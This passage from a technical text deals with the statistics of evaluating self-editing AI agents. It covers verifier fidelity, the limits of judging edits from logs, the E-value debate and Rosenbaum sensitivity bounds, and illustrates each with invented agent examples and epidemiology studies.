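Some tasks also have consequences that an evaluator can't undo, such as a payment or an email to a customer. A simulated environment avoids them but may behave differently from the real one. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that averaging more runs can't generally remove a systematic error in the replay. If a simulated shop always accepts refunds, for example, a thousand runs won't show how the agent handles a refusal.

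### Improvement Fidelity

Even an accurate copy of today's tasks may not predict how an edit performs in use, because deploying the new version can change its surroundings. When a self-driving car changes lanes, other drivers react. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, write M[π] for the environment that results from deploying a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. When π′ replaces π, the two gains to compare are:

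Δ_V = J_V(π′) − J_V(π)

Δ* = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π])

J_V is the score from the verifier, a test that takes few resources to run, and J is the value in actual use. Δ_V is the gain the verifier measures, and Δ* is the gain after deployment. Improvement Fidelity is the degree to which the measured gains have the same signs and order as the real ones. The error is the average of a loss L(Δ_V, Δ*) over the edits the agent proposes, not over all possible policies.

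A verifier can be accurate overall and still misjudge every proposed edit. Suppose there are 101 policies with true values of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the verifier scores them all correctly except that it swaps the values of 0.50 and 0.51. Its average error is only 0.0002, and its ranking is almost perfect. But if the agent always proposes replacing the policy worth 0.51 with the one worth 0.50, the verifier reports a gain of 0.01 every time, when the change actually causes a loss of 0.01. With more policies, the average error can be made arbitrarily close to zero while the verifier still misjudges every proposed edit.

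Another result in the paper explains why the loss in this example is small. If no policy's score is off by more than ε, no measured gain can be off by more than 2ε, so the measured gain has the right sign whenever the true change is larger than 2ε. The risk is greatest for edits whose effects are small compared with the verifier's errors. The proof holds even if the environment doesn't react to the agent.

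All the experiments were simulations that tested policies for games and driving, not language-model agents that rewrite their own code. The main set had 90 decisions, with 30 from each of two small poker games, Leduc and Kuhn, and 30 from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. In 51 of the 90, none of the options the verifier rated best was among the best after deployment. This count measures how often the verifier picked the wrong option, but not how much worse that option performed.

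Edits that look good to the verifier can turn out to be harmful much more often when opponents react to them. In a separate Leduc poker experiment, 2.5% of such edits were harmful when opponents adapted for one step, compared with 51.7% when they adapted for eight. This may happen less often with coding agents, because most of their users, unlike poker opponents, don't benefit from exploiting the agent's weaknesses.

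The same paper proposes PIVOT-KG, a method for choosing which candidates to test under deployment conditions so that testing uses fewer resources. PIVOT-KG uses earlier cases to estimate how far off the verifier tends to be. It then picks the test with the largest expected reduction in regret (the value lost by not choosing the best option) relative to the resources the test uses. Each test runs the incumbent and the candidate from the same starting state with matched random events.

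PIVOT-KG's results were mixed. With two tests per decision, it reduced average regret in Leduc to 0.009, compared with 0.046 for randomly chosen tests. It made little difference in Kuhn, and the Melting Pot result was too uncertain to interpret. In a driving simulator with eight candidates and four tests, it reduced regret from 0.0435 to 0.0055. In an earlier driving experiment, it did worse than random choice when it could run only one test.

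A random split of live tasks may also miss the effects of full deployment. If the new version handles only a tenth of the work, users and competitors will mostly react to the old one. To measure the full effect, a developer would have to give the versions to separate groups, such as different companies, and allow each group time to adapt.

### When only logs remain

Sometimes no controlled comparison is possible. The provider may have retired the old version's model, or nobody may have saved the environment it ran in. Withholding a security fix at random could expose users to harm. In such cases, the developer may have only a log of what each version did.

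Comparing runs within an agent's logs can make a harmful change look like an improvement. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) tested 17 models that could search a library of skills. In one sample of 80 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on those where it didn't, but it had tended to retrieve skills on easier tasks. On the tasks where it retrieved one, it scored 9.1 points lower than it did on the same tasks without access to the library.

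The paired figure is also a confounded estimate of the skills' effect, because the model's behaviour during the run determined which tasks it covers. Zhang points out that an agent may search more often after an early mistake, which would make even a harmless skill look damaging. Comparing all tasks with and without the library avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of having access to the library rather than the effect of using a skill.

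Combining old logs doesn't reproduce what a new version would have done. Gonuguntla used separate logs of each model to try to predict the result of switching models partway through a task. The method missed all three actual successes and predicted two that didn't happen. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the later steps still matched the logged run.

Zhang accepts that logs can support a causal estimate under conditions much like the three in *Causal Inference*, but adds another for decisions made during a run. After the decision, the logged agent must behave the same way as the agent whose performance the analyst wants to predict, or the analyst must correct for the difference.

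Detailed records don't guarantee that these conditions hold. *Organon* (2026) describes a research agent that revises its own components and logs its reasons, the changes and the scores that follow. For 21 tasks, the paper reports how much of the improvement came after the first revision, but it does not estimate how much each revision contributed. Scores might have kept rising without the revisions, because the agent was still searching.

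## E-values and the dispute over their use

A developer who has only a log can't rule out hidden differences between the two versions' tasks, but can calculate how large those differences would have to be to account for the whole gain. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. The developer then has to judge whether differences that large are plausible.

The E-value, which is unrelated to betting e-values, reduces the calculation to one number that anyone can work out from a risk ratio. Medical researchers adopted it quickly. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) reports that the 2017 paper introducing it had 1,431 citations by September 2021. Sjölander, Greenland and other critics think the number is often misleading.

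### Cornfield's argument about smoking

In a study from the 1950s, smokers were 10.73 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smoking did not cause lung cancer, such a gene would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

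To see why, suppose the gene is only five times as common among smokers. A thousand smokers then include five times as many carriers as a thousand non-smokers, and fewer people without the gene. If smoking doesn't change anyone's risk, the smokers can't have more than five times as many cancers.

Leppälä notes in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (2023) that Cornfield proved only this half of what statisticians now call the Cornfield inequalities. James Schlesselman later added that the gene must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least 10.73. A gene that multiplies the risk by five can't create a more than fivefold gap between smokers and non-smokers, even if every smoker carries it and no non-smoker does.

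The same reasoning applies to the invented example of a self-edit, where success rose from 40% to 54%, a risk ratio of 1.35. To explain the whole gain, a confounder must be at least 1.35 times as common among the candidate's tasks as among the incumbent's, and must make success at least 1.35 times as likely. Task difficulty meets both conditions, since easy tasks made up 58% of the candidate's work and 30% of the incumbent's, a ratio of 1.93, and both versions solved easy tasks 3.0 times as often as hard ones.

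The ratio of 1.93 compares how common easy tasks are under each version. Leppälä points out that the reverse ratio, which compares how often easy and hard tasks go to the candidate, can be close to 1 however strong the confounding is. Suppose the candidate had handled 20,000 tasks instead of 1,000, still with 58% of them easy. It would have handled 97% of all easy tasks and 92% of all hard ones. That ratio is only 1.06, yet the task mix would still account for the whole gain.

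### The bounding factor

Cornfield's conditions treat the two ratios separately. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, found a stricter condition that combines them.

The simplest case is a useless edit and a single yes-or-no confounder. Suppose easy tasks are b times as likely to succeed as hard ones, and make up a share p₁ of the candidate's tasks and p₀ of the incumbent's. The success rate on hard tasks cancels out, and the observed risk ratio is:

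[1 + (b − 1)p₁] / [1 + (b − 1)p₀]

In the example this is (1 + 2 × 0.58) / (1 + 2 × 0.30) = 2.16 / 1.60 = 1.35. Now write a for p₁/p₀ and hold both a and b fixed. The observed ratio grows as easy tasks become more common under both versions. It peaks when all the candidate's tasks are easy, so that p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/a. Substituting these values gives the largest false gain that the confounder can create:

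bounding factor = ab / (a + b − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele proved that the same limit holds for any confounder or set of confounders, including those that affect one version more than the other. For a confounder with many levels, a is the largest value, across levels, of a level's share of the candidate's tasks divided by its share of the incumbent's. b is the success rate at the best level divided by the rate at the worst, for whichever version gives the larger ratio.

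If the edit has a real effect, the true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by the bounding factor. In the smoking example, a gene with both ratios at 10.73 would satisfy Cornfield's conditions, but its bounding factor is only 5.63, so smoking would still multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 10.73 / 5.63 = 1.91.

In the self-edit example, the factor is 1.93 × 3.0 / (1.93 + 3.0 − 1) = 1.47. Task difficulty could therefore explain any observed ratio up to 1.47, including the 1.35 in the log. Difficulty inflates the ratio by a factor of only 1.35 here, because the candidate's tasks weren't all easy.

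### From two ratios to one

A pair of ratios is awkward to report. VanderWeele and Ding therefore considered the case where the two are equal. If both are E, the bounding factor is E² / (2E − 1). Setting it equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, and the only solution above 1 is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the self-edit, E = 1.35 + √(1.35 × 0.35) = 2.04. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.23 to 1.48, and the same formula gives an E-value of 1.76 for the lower limit. For smoking, the E-value is 20.95, and it is 15.52 for the lower confidence limit of 8.02.

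A confounder can explain the gain even if one of its ratios is below the E-value, provided that the other is high enough. Difficulty's ratio with version is 1.93, slightly below 2.04, but its ratio with success is 3.0, well above the 2.16 that it would need. Other sufficient pairs are:

| Confounder's ratio with version | Ratio with success needed to explain 1.35 | Ratio with success needed to explain the lower limit, 1.23 |
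|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 1.30 |

A confounder can also be too weak to explain away the result even if one of its two ratios exceeds the E-value. With ratios of 2.1 and 1.4, for example, the bounding factor is only 1.18. For this reason, Ding and VanderWeele prefer a table of many pairs of ratios to a single threshold.

The assumption of equal ratios fits many self-edits poorly. When the candidate replaces the incumbent on a set date, something else may change that day. Suppose a website that the agent depends on gets a faster server that morning. All of the candidate's tasks used the new server and none of the incumbent's did, so a, the confounder's ratio with version, is infinite. The bounding factor approaches b as a grows, so the new server needs to make success only 1.35 times as likely to explain the whole gain. The E-value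 of 2.04 therefore overstates how robust the result is to this confounder.

The formula also works for thresholds other than no effect. If a developer will keep an edit only if it raises success by at least 10% in relative terms, confounding needs only to reduce the risk ratio from 1.35 to 1.10. The analyst puts 1.35 / 1.10 = 1.23 into the formula and gets an E-value of 1.76.

### Assumptions and conversions

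The phrase "without assumptions" in Ding and VanderWeele's title applies only to the claim that a confounder must satisfy the inequality to explain a result. Concluding that no such confounder exists, and that the edit therefore works, requires an assumption. The bound also covers only confounding, not a changed grader or runs missing from the log.

VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, explain how to interpret the E-value for the confidence limit. If researchers repeated a study many times, then in at least 95% of the repeats, the true effect would have the same direction as the observed one whenever both of the confounder's true ratios were below this E-value. If the confidence interval includes 1, the E-value for the limit is defined as 1, because no confounder is needed to explain the result.

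The formula requires a risk ratio, so analysts convert other measures to one first. Most of the conversion rules come from *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, and the rule for average scores appears in a 2026 hospital study, *Intervention–analog association between traditional Chinese medicine syndrome load and lipid/C-reactive protein biomarkers*.

| Reported result | Number to put in the formula |
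|---|---|
| Risk ratio below 1 | 1 divided by the ratio |
| Difference between two rates | One adjusted rate divided by the other |
| Odds ratio or hazard ratio, outcome rarer than 15% | The ratio itself |
| Odds ratio, more common outcome | Its square root |
| Hazard ratio (HR), more common outcome | (1 − 0.5^√HR) / (1 − 0.5^√(1/HR)) |
| Difference in average score of d standard deviations | Approximately exp(0.91 × d) |

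A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event, such as finishing a task, happens in two groups. An odds ratio compares their odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. The self-edit's odds ratio is (540/460) / (400/600) = 1.76. Using its square root gives an E-value of 1.99, close to the correct 2.04, while forgetting to take the square root would give 2.92.

For agents that rarely fail, the E-value depends heavily on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. If an edit raises the success rate from 90% to 95%, the risk ratio for success is 1.06 and its E-value is 1.30. The failure rate halves from 10% to 5%, which gives a risk ratio of 2 after inversion and an E-value of 3.41. Both E-values are correct. A confounder's risk ratio with failure can also be much larger than its risk ratio with success, so the analyst has to judge the confounder on the same scale as the E-value.

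### Does the E-value add any information?

Sjölander and Greenland report that critics agree the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio. It contains no information about which confounders exist or how common they are. Two studies with a risk ratio of 1.35 have the same E-value, even if one controlled for 20 well-chosen variables and the other for none. For large risk ratios, the E-value is roughly twice the risk ratio, minus 0.5.

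VanderWeele and colleagues accept this but think the transformation is useful, because few people can do the calculation in their heads. They describe two imaginary studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, one with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.33 and the other from 1.12 to 1.24. Many readers would consider them about equally convincing, but the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49. Confounders with risk ratios near 1.5 for both the exposure and the outcome are rarer than confounders with ratios near 1.25.

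Those two values differ only because of the precision of the studies. If the invented agent's log contained 10,000 tasks per version instead of 1,000, with the same easy and hard shares, the E-value for the limit would rise from 1.76 to 1.95, even though the edit would still do nothing. A higher E-value for the limit may therefore just mean that the analyst has measured a confounded ratio more precisely.

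### Many weak confounders

John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum objected in 2019 that dozens of weak, unknown confounders could together explain a result with a high E-value. For example, suppose the two versions' tasks differ in several small ways, such as request length or codebase age, and each feature is 1.2 times as common among the candidate's tasks and makes success 1.2 times as likely. One such feature can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most 1.2 × 1.2 / 1.4 = 1.03. But if the features are independent and their effects multiply, eleven of them can produce a ratio of 1.35, even though each feature's associations are only 1.2, well below the E-value of 2.04.

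This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to all the confounders taken together, so it is a mistake to compare the E-value with one confounder at a time. A task with all eleven features is 1.2¹¹ ≈ 7.4 times as likely to succeed as a task with none, well above 2.04.

VanderWeele and colleagues discuss the same problem using the example of a study of deaths with an E-value of 5. Several factors together could explain the result, even though no single one may seem strong enough. For example, a young, rich, healthy person in a safe country could easily be a fifth as likely to die as someone old, poor and frail in a country at war. If a study leaves out that many important confounders, they advise researchers to set the data aside and look for better data.

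Sjölander and Greenland disagree with that advice, because the combined ratios can be enormous when the actual bias is small. They demonstrated this with the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, using them to study whether patients who had taken certain anti-inflammatory drugs were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis within five years. They had 14 background variables, including age, sex, type of cancer and occupation. They treated the risk ratio of 1.15 that they got after controlling for all 14 as the truth, and then pretended that some of the variables were missing.

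With none of the 14 confounders controlled for, the risk ratio was 1.24 and its E-value was 1.79. The confounders' true combined ratios were at least 9.93 with the drugs and 261 with the diagnosis. An analyst who knew these ratios could have concluded only that the true risk ratio was at least 0.13, which is almost uninformative. Yet omitting the confounders had inflated the risk ratio by just 7%. Controlling for the five most influential confounders reduced the bias to below 1%, but the guaranteed minimum for the true risk ratio was still only 0.70. It rose above 1 only after the researchers had controlled for 11.

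The ratio of 261 compares the highest-risk combination of characteristics with the lowest-risk one. Very few patients may have either combination, so these patients may hardly affect the average. Sjölander and Greenland conclude that a high E-value shouldn't reassure anyone when many confounders are missing, and that a low one shouldn't cause alarm. Their simulation assumes that the 14 variables capture all the confounding, and other data might contain more bias. But one realistic case is enough to show that the combined ratios are a poor guide to the size of the bias.

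As a partial answer, VanderWeele and colleagues propose grouping a confounder's values into a few broad categories. In their example, the confounder can be any whole number from zero up, and its ratio is infinite with the exposure and 55.6 with the outcome. Merging all values of four or more lowers the ratios to 2.17 and 1.55, and controlling for the merged version still brings the estimate within 1% of the truth. The bounding factor is then 1.23, compared with an actual bias of 1.05. Sjölander and Greenland accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can guess the ratios for hypothetical categories of an unmeasured variable.

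### Worst cases that rarely happen

The E-value is based on the most damaging distribution a confounder could have. A confounder with both ratios at 2.04 can explain the self-edit's gain only if all of the candidate's tasks and 49% of the incumbent's have the favourable feature. If 10% of the candidate's tasks and 4.9% of the incumbent's have it, the ratios are the same but the false gain is only 5%. Richard MacLehose and several co-authors, including Greenland, argued in 2021 that a method with so few assumptions may be too conservative to be informative. Sjölander and Greenland add that the extreme distribution is not visible in the formula, so users may not notice the problem.

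VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the E-value is very conservative for rare confounders and suggest avoiding it when the analyst knows the confounder is rare.

An example from Leppälä shows how much such knowledge can change a conclusion. Children who were never breastfed have about 1.6 times the odds of later developing type 2 diabetes. Mothers' diabetes might explain this, since it makes diabetes more likely in their children and may also make breastfeeding harder. In the worst case, this explanation requires diabetes to be about 1.35 times as common among mothers who never breastfed as among those who did. One published estimate is 1.36, which makes the explanation seem possible, but the worst case also requires most mothers to have diabetes. If fewer than 30% of those who breastfed have it, the odds ratio between never breastfeeding and the mother's diabetes is at most 1.63, while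 the explanation needs at least 5.7 according to a bound for odds ratios. Three of the original studies had information on parents' diabetes, and controlling for it and other factors barely changed their combined result.

Greenland also argued that unmeasured confounders often overlap with measured ones, so controlling for age and sex, for example, removes part of the unmeasured confounders' influence. VanderWeele and colleagues similarly argue that income may cause little further bias in a study that already controls for education, occupation and home ownership. The E-value applies only to the confounding that remains after controlling for the measured variables.

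MacLehose and his co-authors went further and called E-values for unsuspected confounders "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia". They said that epidemiology has no history of plausible findings being overturned by the discovery of an unsuspected confounder. Researchers who study agents have less reason for such confidence. For example, Yu and colleagues found that Devin's apparent benefit from a co-author almost disappeared when they compared pull requests within the same project.

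An analyst who finds ratios hard to guess can work with success rates instead. The method in Peña (2021), *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, needs only the highest and lowest success rates that any kind of task could have under either version. If these are 75% and 25% for the self-edit, the true risk ratio must lie between 0.69 and 1.98. The bounding factor gives a higher lower limit, 1.35 / 1.47 = 0.92, because it also uses the ratio relating the confounder to version. In Peña's simulations, the bounding factor usually but not always gave tighter limits, so Peña suggests calculating both.

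The two sides agree about one use. Sjölander and Greenland accept the E-value as a quick check for a single known confounder that wasn't measured. A high value may then be enough to show that the confounder doesn't need further study. They think this situation is uncommon, since most studies have many possible confounders. VanderWeele replied to the critics in 2022 with a defence titled *Are Greenland, Ioannidis and Poole opposed to the Cornfield conditions?* The title refers to the common origin of the E-value and the Cornfield conditions, but the critics mainly object to how people interpret the result.

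### Adjustments that raise both the bias and the E-value

Controlling for a variable can make the remaining confounding worse if the variable affects which version runs but has no other connection to success. Statisticians call this bias amplification.

A staged release could produce it. In another invented example, half the tasks are easy, and both versions solve 75% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones. The developer has randomly placed customers in an early or a late release group, each with the same mix of tasks. The candidate is assigned 90% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones in the early group, and 30% and 10% in the late group. If the analyst ignores the groups, the candidate succeeds 55% of the time and the incumbent 45%, a false gain of 1.22 with an E-value of 1.74. If the analyst standardises across the two groups, the false gain rises to 1.37 and the E-value to 2.08. They rise because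 much of the variation in which version ran came from the release group and was harmless. Controlling for the group removes that variation and leaves the variation related to difficulty.

In *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024) studied a related problem with simulated medical data. All three work for Medtronic, a medical device maker. They generated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 patients at each of ten levels of correlation between measured and unmeasured confounders. They estimated the risk ratio, whose true value was about 1.07, by ordinary regression, by matching similar patients and by inverse probability weighting.

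Matching and weighting balanced the measured confounder but sometimes made the unmeasured ones less balanced. More biased estimates had higher E-values. At the highest correlation, weighting gave a typical risk ratio of 1.148. The standard formula gives this estimate an E-value of 1.56, while the E-value for the true ratio is 1.34. Barrette and colleagues conclude that E-values can create false confidence.

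That conclusion is right, but it follows from the formula, since anything that inflates a risk ratio above 1 also raises its E-value. The simulation is less clear evidence against adjustment, because at every correlation the typical weighted estimate was closer to the truth than the unadjusted one. The effect was also real in every dataset, so a high E-value would have misled readers about its size but not its existence.

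### How researchers use E-values

In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020), Blum, Tan and Ioannidis searched for every paper up to the end of 2018 that cited the method's founding papers and calculated E-values for its own data. They found 87 papers with 516 E-values. Only 14 concluded that confounding probably threatened at least some of their main results, and only 19 compared their E-values with the likely strength of confounders in their field.

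The size of the E-value seemed to have little to do with the conclusions:

| Authors' view of confounding | Number of E-values | Median E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to affect the result | 43 | 1.88 |
| Unlikely to affect the result | 348 | 1.82 |
| No comment | 125 | 2.02 |

Some overlap is reasonable, because the same E-value can be reassuring in one field and worrying in another. But so few papers compared their E-values with real confounders that many authors probably had no firm basis for their view. The invented self-edit, which does nothing, has an E-value higher than all three medians.

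VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, found slightly better results for the E-values for confidence limits, with a median of 1.49 where authors thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.28 where they thought it likely. But 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate. For at least a quarter of the results where authors thought confounding unlikely to matter, the E-value for the limit was 1, so chance alone could explain them.

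Researchers who didn't report E-values were hardly more careful about unmeasured confounding. Blum and colleagues matched 69 of the papers that used E-values with others from the same journal issues, and 52 of the 69 comparison papers didn't mention unmeasured confounding.

Recent papers still attach labels to E-values. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia in advanced maternal age pregnant women* (2026) gives an E-value of 1.73 (1.46 for the confidence limit) and calls the result "moderately robust". Both values are lower than those for the useless self-edit.

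### A threshold for causality

Some authors go further and use a fixed E-value threshold as a test of causation. Reece and Hulse (2022), in *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview*, compared rates of 28 types of cancer with drug use across US states. They write that an effect typically needs an E-value of at least 1.25 to count as potentially causal. They conclude that cannabis compounds are important causes of cancer and that "quantitative criteria implying causality are fulfilled". *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver of Increasing Testicular Cancer Rates across the USA* uses the same threshold. *European Epidemiological Patterns of Cannabis- and Substance-Related Body Wall Congenital Anomalies* states that hidden confounding "can be discounted" because most of its E-values are moderate or high.

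An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.04. With a cut-off of 1.25, a rise in an agent's success rate from 40% to 41.7% could count as causal if the log were large enough to rule out chance. VanderWeele and Mathur say that they and their colleagues never proposed a cut-off, because what counts as a large E-value depends on the outcome, the exposure and the variables already controlled for.

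Reece and Hulse's E-values are also far too large to be meaningful. The highest, for cannabidiol, is about 2 × 10¹⁸ even at the confidence limit. The cause seems to be the unit of exposure. For smoking, one unit is apparently the difference between a state where nobody smokes and a state where everybody does. Their regression slope for smoking and lung cancer is 206.7 and the standard deviation is 8.5, so one unit corresponds to a difference of 24.3 standard deviations. The conversion for average scores then gives a risk ratio of about 4 billion and an E-value of about 8 billion, which matches the published figure. For a difference of ten percentage points in smoking, the same slope gives an E-value of about 18.

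VanderWeele and colleagues warn that analysts can often raise an E-value by comparing more extreme levels of exposure. They think this is partly justified, since groups that differ more in exposure probably also differ more in their hidden confounders. But it means that readers can't interpret an E-value without knowing which exposure levels were compared.

The regressions in this part of the work also controlled for nothing else. Reece and Hulse estimated exposure to each compound by multiplying a state's cannabis use by the compound's concentration in drugs seized by federal agents. Since concentrations changed over the years, anything else that changed nationally, such as cancer screening, could create an association.

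### What to report with an E-value

VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers report the E-value for the confidence limit as well as for the estimate, name specific confounders they may have missed, and compare the E-value with observed associations. Those associations can come from earlier studies that measured the missing confounder or from variables in the researchers' own data. If a study has many outcomes, a table could list the three variables most strongly associated with each one.

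For the self-edit, a developer would report E-values of 2.04 and 1.76 and name task difficulty as the likeliest missing confounder. The developer can use earlier agent logs to gauge how strong that confounder might be. Bob's average score for strategic sessions was 1.73 times its average for triage. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, an unchanged agent succeeded about 1.9 times as often on early tasks as on later ones. These ratios are close to the E-values, so the developer should conclude that task difficulty could plausibly explain the gain, particularly if the candidate and incumbent ran at different times.

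A measured variable's association with success depends on what else the analyst has controlled for and may differ between workloads. The developer should also estimate how strongly the missing confounder is associated with version, because the association with success is only one of the two ratios the E-value concerns.

Authors may also calculate an E-value and leave it out if it is low. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect that this is common, because published E-values for confidence limits tend to be higher than those that other researchers calculated for whole fields. They propose that journals require some sensitivity analysis, not necessarily an E-value, in every observational study that makes a causal claim. A developer could calculate an E-value for every self-edit judged from a log, including those the gate rejected.

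## Rosenbaum bounds for matched comparisons

E-values measure how strong a confounder must be to explain the ratio of two success rates. Rosenbaum bounds, which Paul Rosenbaum published in 1987, address the same problem for matched pairs.

Matching means pairing each treated case with an untreated one that has the same measured characteristics, and comparing results only within pairs. In *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions*, Heng and Small (2020) used matching to study whether a tendency to anger causes heart problems. They paired 54 men who had often felt angry in the previous week with 54 who hadn't, matching them on age, education, body mass, drinking, smoking and childhood maltreatment.

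A developer could judge a self-edit by pairing each task in the candidate's log with one from the incumbent's log that involved the same code repository and a request of similar length. Unlike in paired replay, each pair contains two different tasks, and one may be harder in a way nobody measured.

Suppose the developer in the invented example forms 1,000 independent before-and-after pairs, but the characteristics used for matching have nothing to do with difficulty. With success rates of 54% and 40%, the expected results are:

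| | Incumbent succeeds | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate succeeds | 216 pairs | 324 pairs |
| Candidate fails | 184 pairs | 276 pairs |

The usual test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the 508 discordant pairs, in which one version succeeded and the other failed. The candidate succeeded in 324 of them, or 64%.

### The worst-case test

If the edit does nothing, the task that succeeded in a discordant pair would have succeeded under either version, so the candidate "wins" the pair only if it happened to get that task. The test therefore depends on the probability that it did.

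Let π₁ and π₂ be the chances that the two tasks in a pair go to the candidate. Rosenbaum's model assumes that, for tasks with the same measured characteristics, the odds differ by at most a factor of Γ (gamma):

1/Γ ≤ [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] ≤ Γ

A Γ of 1 means that matching has worked as well as a coin toss. Since exactly one task in each pair went to the candidate, the chance that it was the first is

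π₁(1 − π₂) / [π₁(1 − π₂) + π₂(1 − π₁)]

The odds corresponding to this chance are the ratio in the middle of the model, so they are at most Γ to 1, and the chance is at most Γ/(1 + Γ).

The analyst doesn't know the true chance in any pair, so the test assumes that hidden bias favours the candidate as much as Γ allows in every discordant pair. The largest possible p-value is then the probability of at least 324 wins in 508 independent trials, each with a win probability of Γ/(1 + Γ):

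| Γ | Largest chance that the candidate wins a discordant pair | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Below 0.000000001 |
| 1.25 | 55.6% | 0.0001 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.045 |
| 1.6 | 61.5% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.92 |

At the usual 5% level, the result loses significance just above Γ = 1.5. Easy tasks went to the candidate with odds of 580 to 300 and hard tasks with odds of 420 to 700, so difficulty multiplied the odds by about 3.2. An analyst who mistakenly believed that hidden differences changed the odds by less than a factor of 1.5 would conclude that the edit worked.

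### Splitting Γ into two associations

Γ limits only the confounder's association with the agent's version. Bonvini and Kennedy (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding*, note that this kind of analysis often leaves the confounder's association with the outcome unrestricted. The worst case is then a confounder that predicts almost perfectly which task in a pair will succeed.

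Rosenbaum and Silber (2009), in *Amplification of Sensitivity Analysis in Matched Observational Studies*, proposed a way to restate Γ in terms of less extreme confounders. Suppose one task in a pair has some hidden advantage. The advantage multiplies the odds that this task goes to the candidate by Λ (lambda), and the odds that it is the one that succeeds in a discordant pair by Δ (delta). The candidate wins if the advantaged task goes to the candidate and succeeds, or if it goes to the incumbent and fails. Adding the chances of these two cases and converting the total to odds gives:

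Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

A Γ of 1.5 corresponds to a confounder with Λ = 2 and Δ = 4, since (2 × 4 + 1) / (2 + 4) = 1.5. It also corresponds to many other pairs of values.

For task difficulty, Λ is 3.2. In a discordant pair with one easy and one hard task, the easy task is nine times as likely as the hard one to be the success (0.75 × 0.75 compared with 0.25 × 0.25), so Δ is 9. The formula gives a Γ of 2.45, which is well above 1.5, so difficulty is strong enough to overturn the result.

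For the faster server that arrived on the day of the edit, Λ is infinite, so Γ equals Δ. If the server alone raised success from 40% to 50%, Δ would be 1.5, about enough to make the result no longer significant.

If a developer compares the change in an edited agent's results over time with the change in an unedited agent's, the formula in *Patterns of Effects and Sensitivity Analysis for Differences-in-Differences* (2019) replaces the one for matched pairs. For a Γ of 2 and a Λ of 3, the required Δ is 5 with matched pairs but about 2.65 with this design.

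VanderWeele and colleagues point out that amplification assumes a particular model of how the confounder affects the outcome, while the E-value doesn't. They also warn that people often read odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. If one group has a 70% chance of treatment and another has a 30% chance, the odds differ by a factor of 5.4 but the probabilities by only 2.33, so someone who confuses the two will think a result is more robust than it is.

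### What the test assumes

The basic model requires close matches, because remaining differences in measured characteristics between paired tasks add their own bias. *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2023) finds that the usual bounds are often too pessimistic after imperfect matching, because the worst case can involve a pattern of hidden bias that contradicts the measured differences.

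The pairs must also be independent, because the standard calculation multiplies their assignment probabilities (*Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies*, 2026). A shared outage or a common memory can make many pairs succeed or fail together, so the log contains less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. In an extreme case, recording every pair twice would raise the limit in the invented example from 1.51 to 1.58 without adding any information.

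In its basic form, the test also tests the sharp null hypothesis that the edit doesn't change the result of any task. Rejecting this hypothesis doesn't show that the edit helps on average, because the hypothesis is also false if the edit fixes some tasks and breaks just as many others.

Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, gives a test for the hypothesis that the edit brings no net gain. In the invented example, the edit might have caused the candidate's success in all 216 pairs where both versions succeeded, and its failure in 216 of the 276 pairs where both failed. These effects cancel out, but without the edit all 432 pairs would have been discordant, half in each direction. The worst-case comparison is then 540 wins to 400, and the result loses significance near Γ = 1.2 instead of 1.5. The limit of 1.5 still applies if the developer can safely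 assume that the edit never turns a success into a failure.

### Design sensitivity

The limit of 1.5 depends on both the size of the apparent gain and the number of pairs. In 2004 Rosenbaum introduced design sensitivity to separate the two. Design sensitivity is the amount of hidden bias that would make "no effect" plausible even in a very large sample.

In the invented example, the design sensitivity for the sharp null hypothesis is 324/184 = 1.76. With the same success rates, the significance limit would rise from 1.5 to 1.68 with 10,000 pairs and to 1.73 with 100,000, but it could never pass 1.76.

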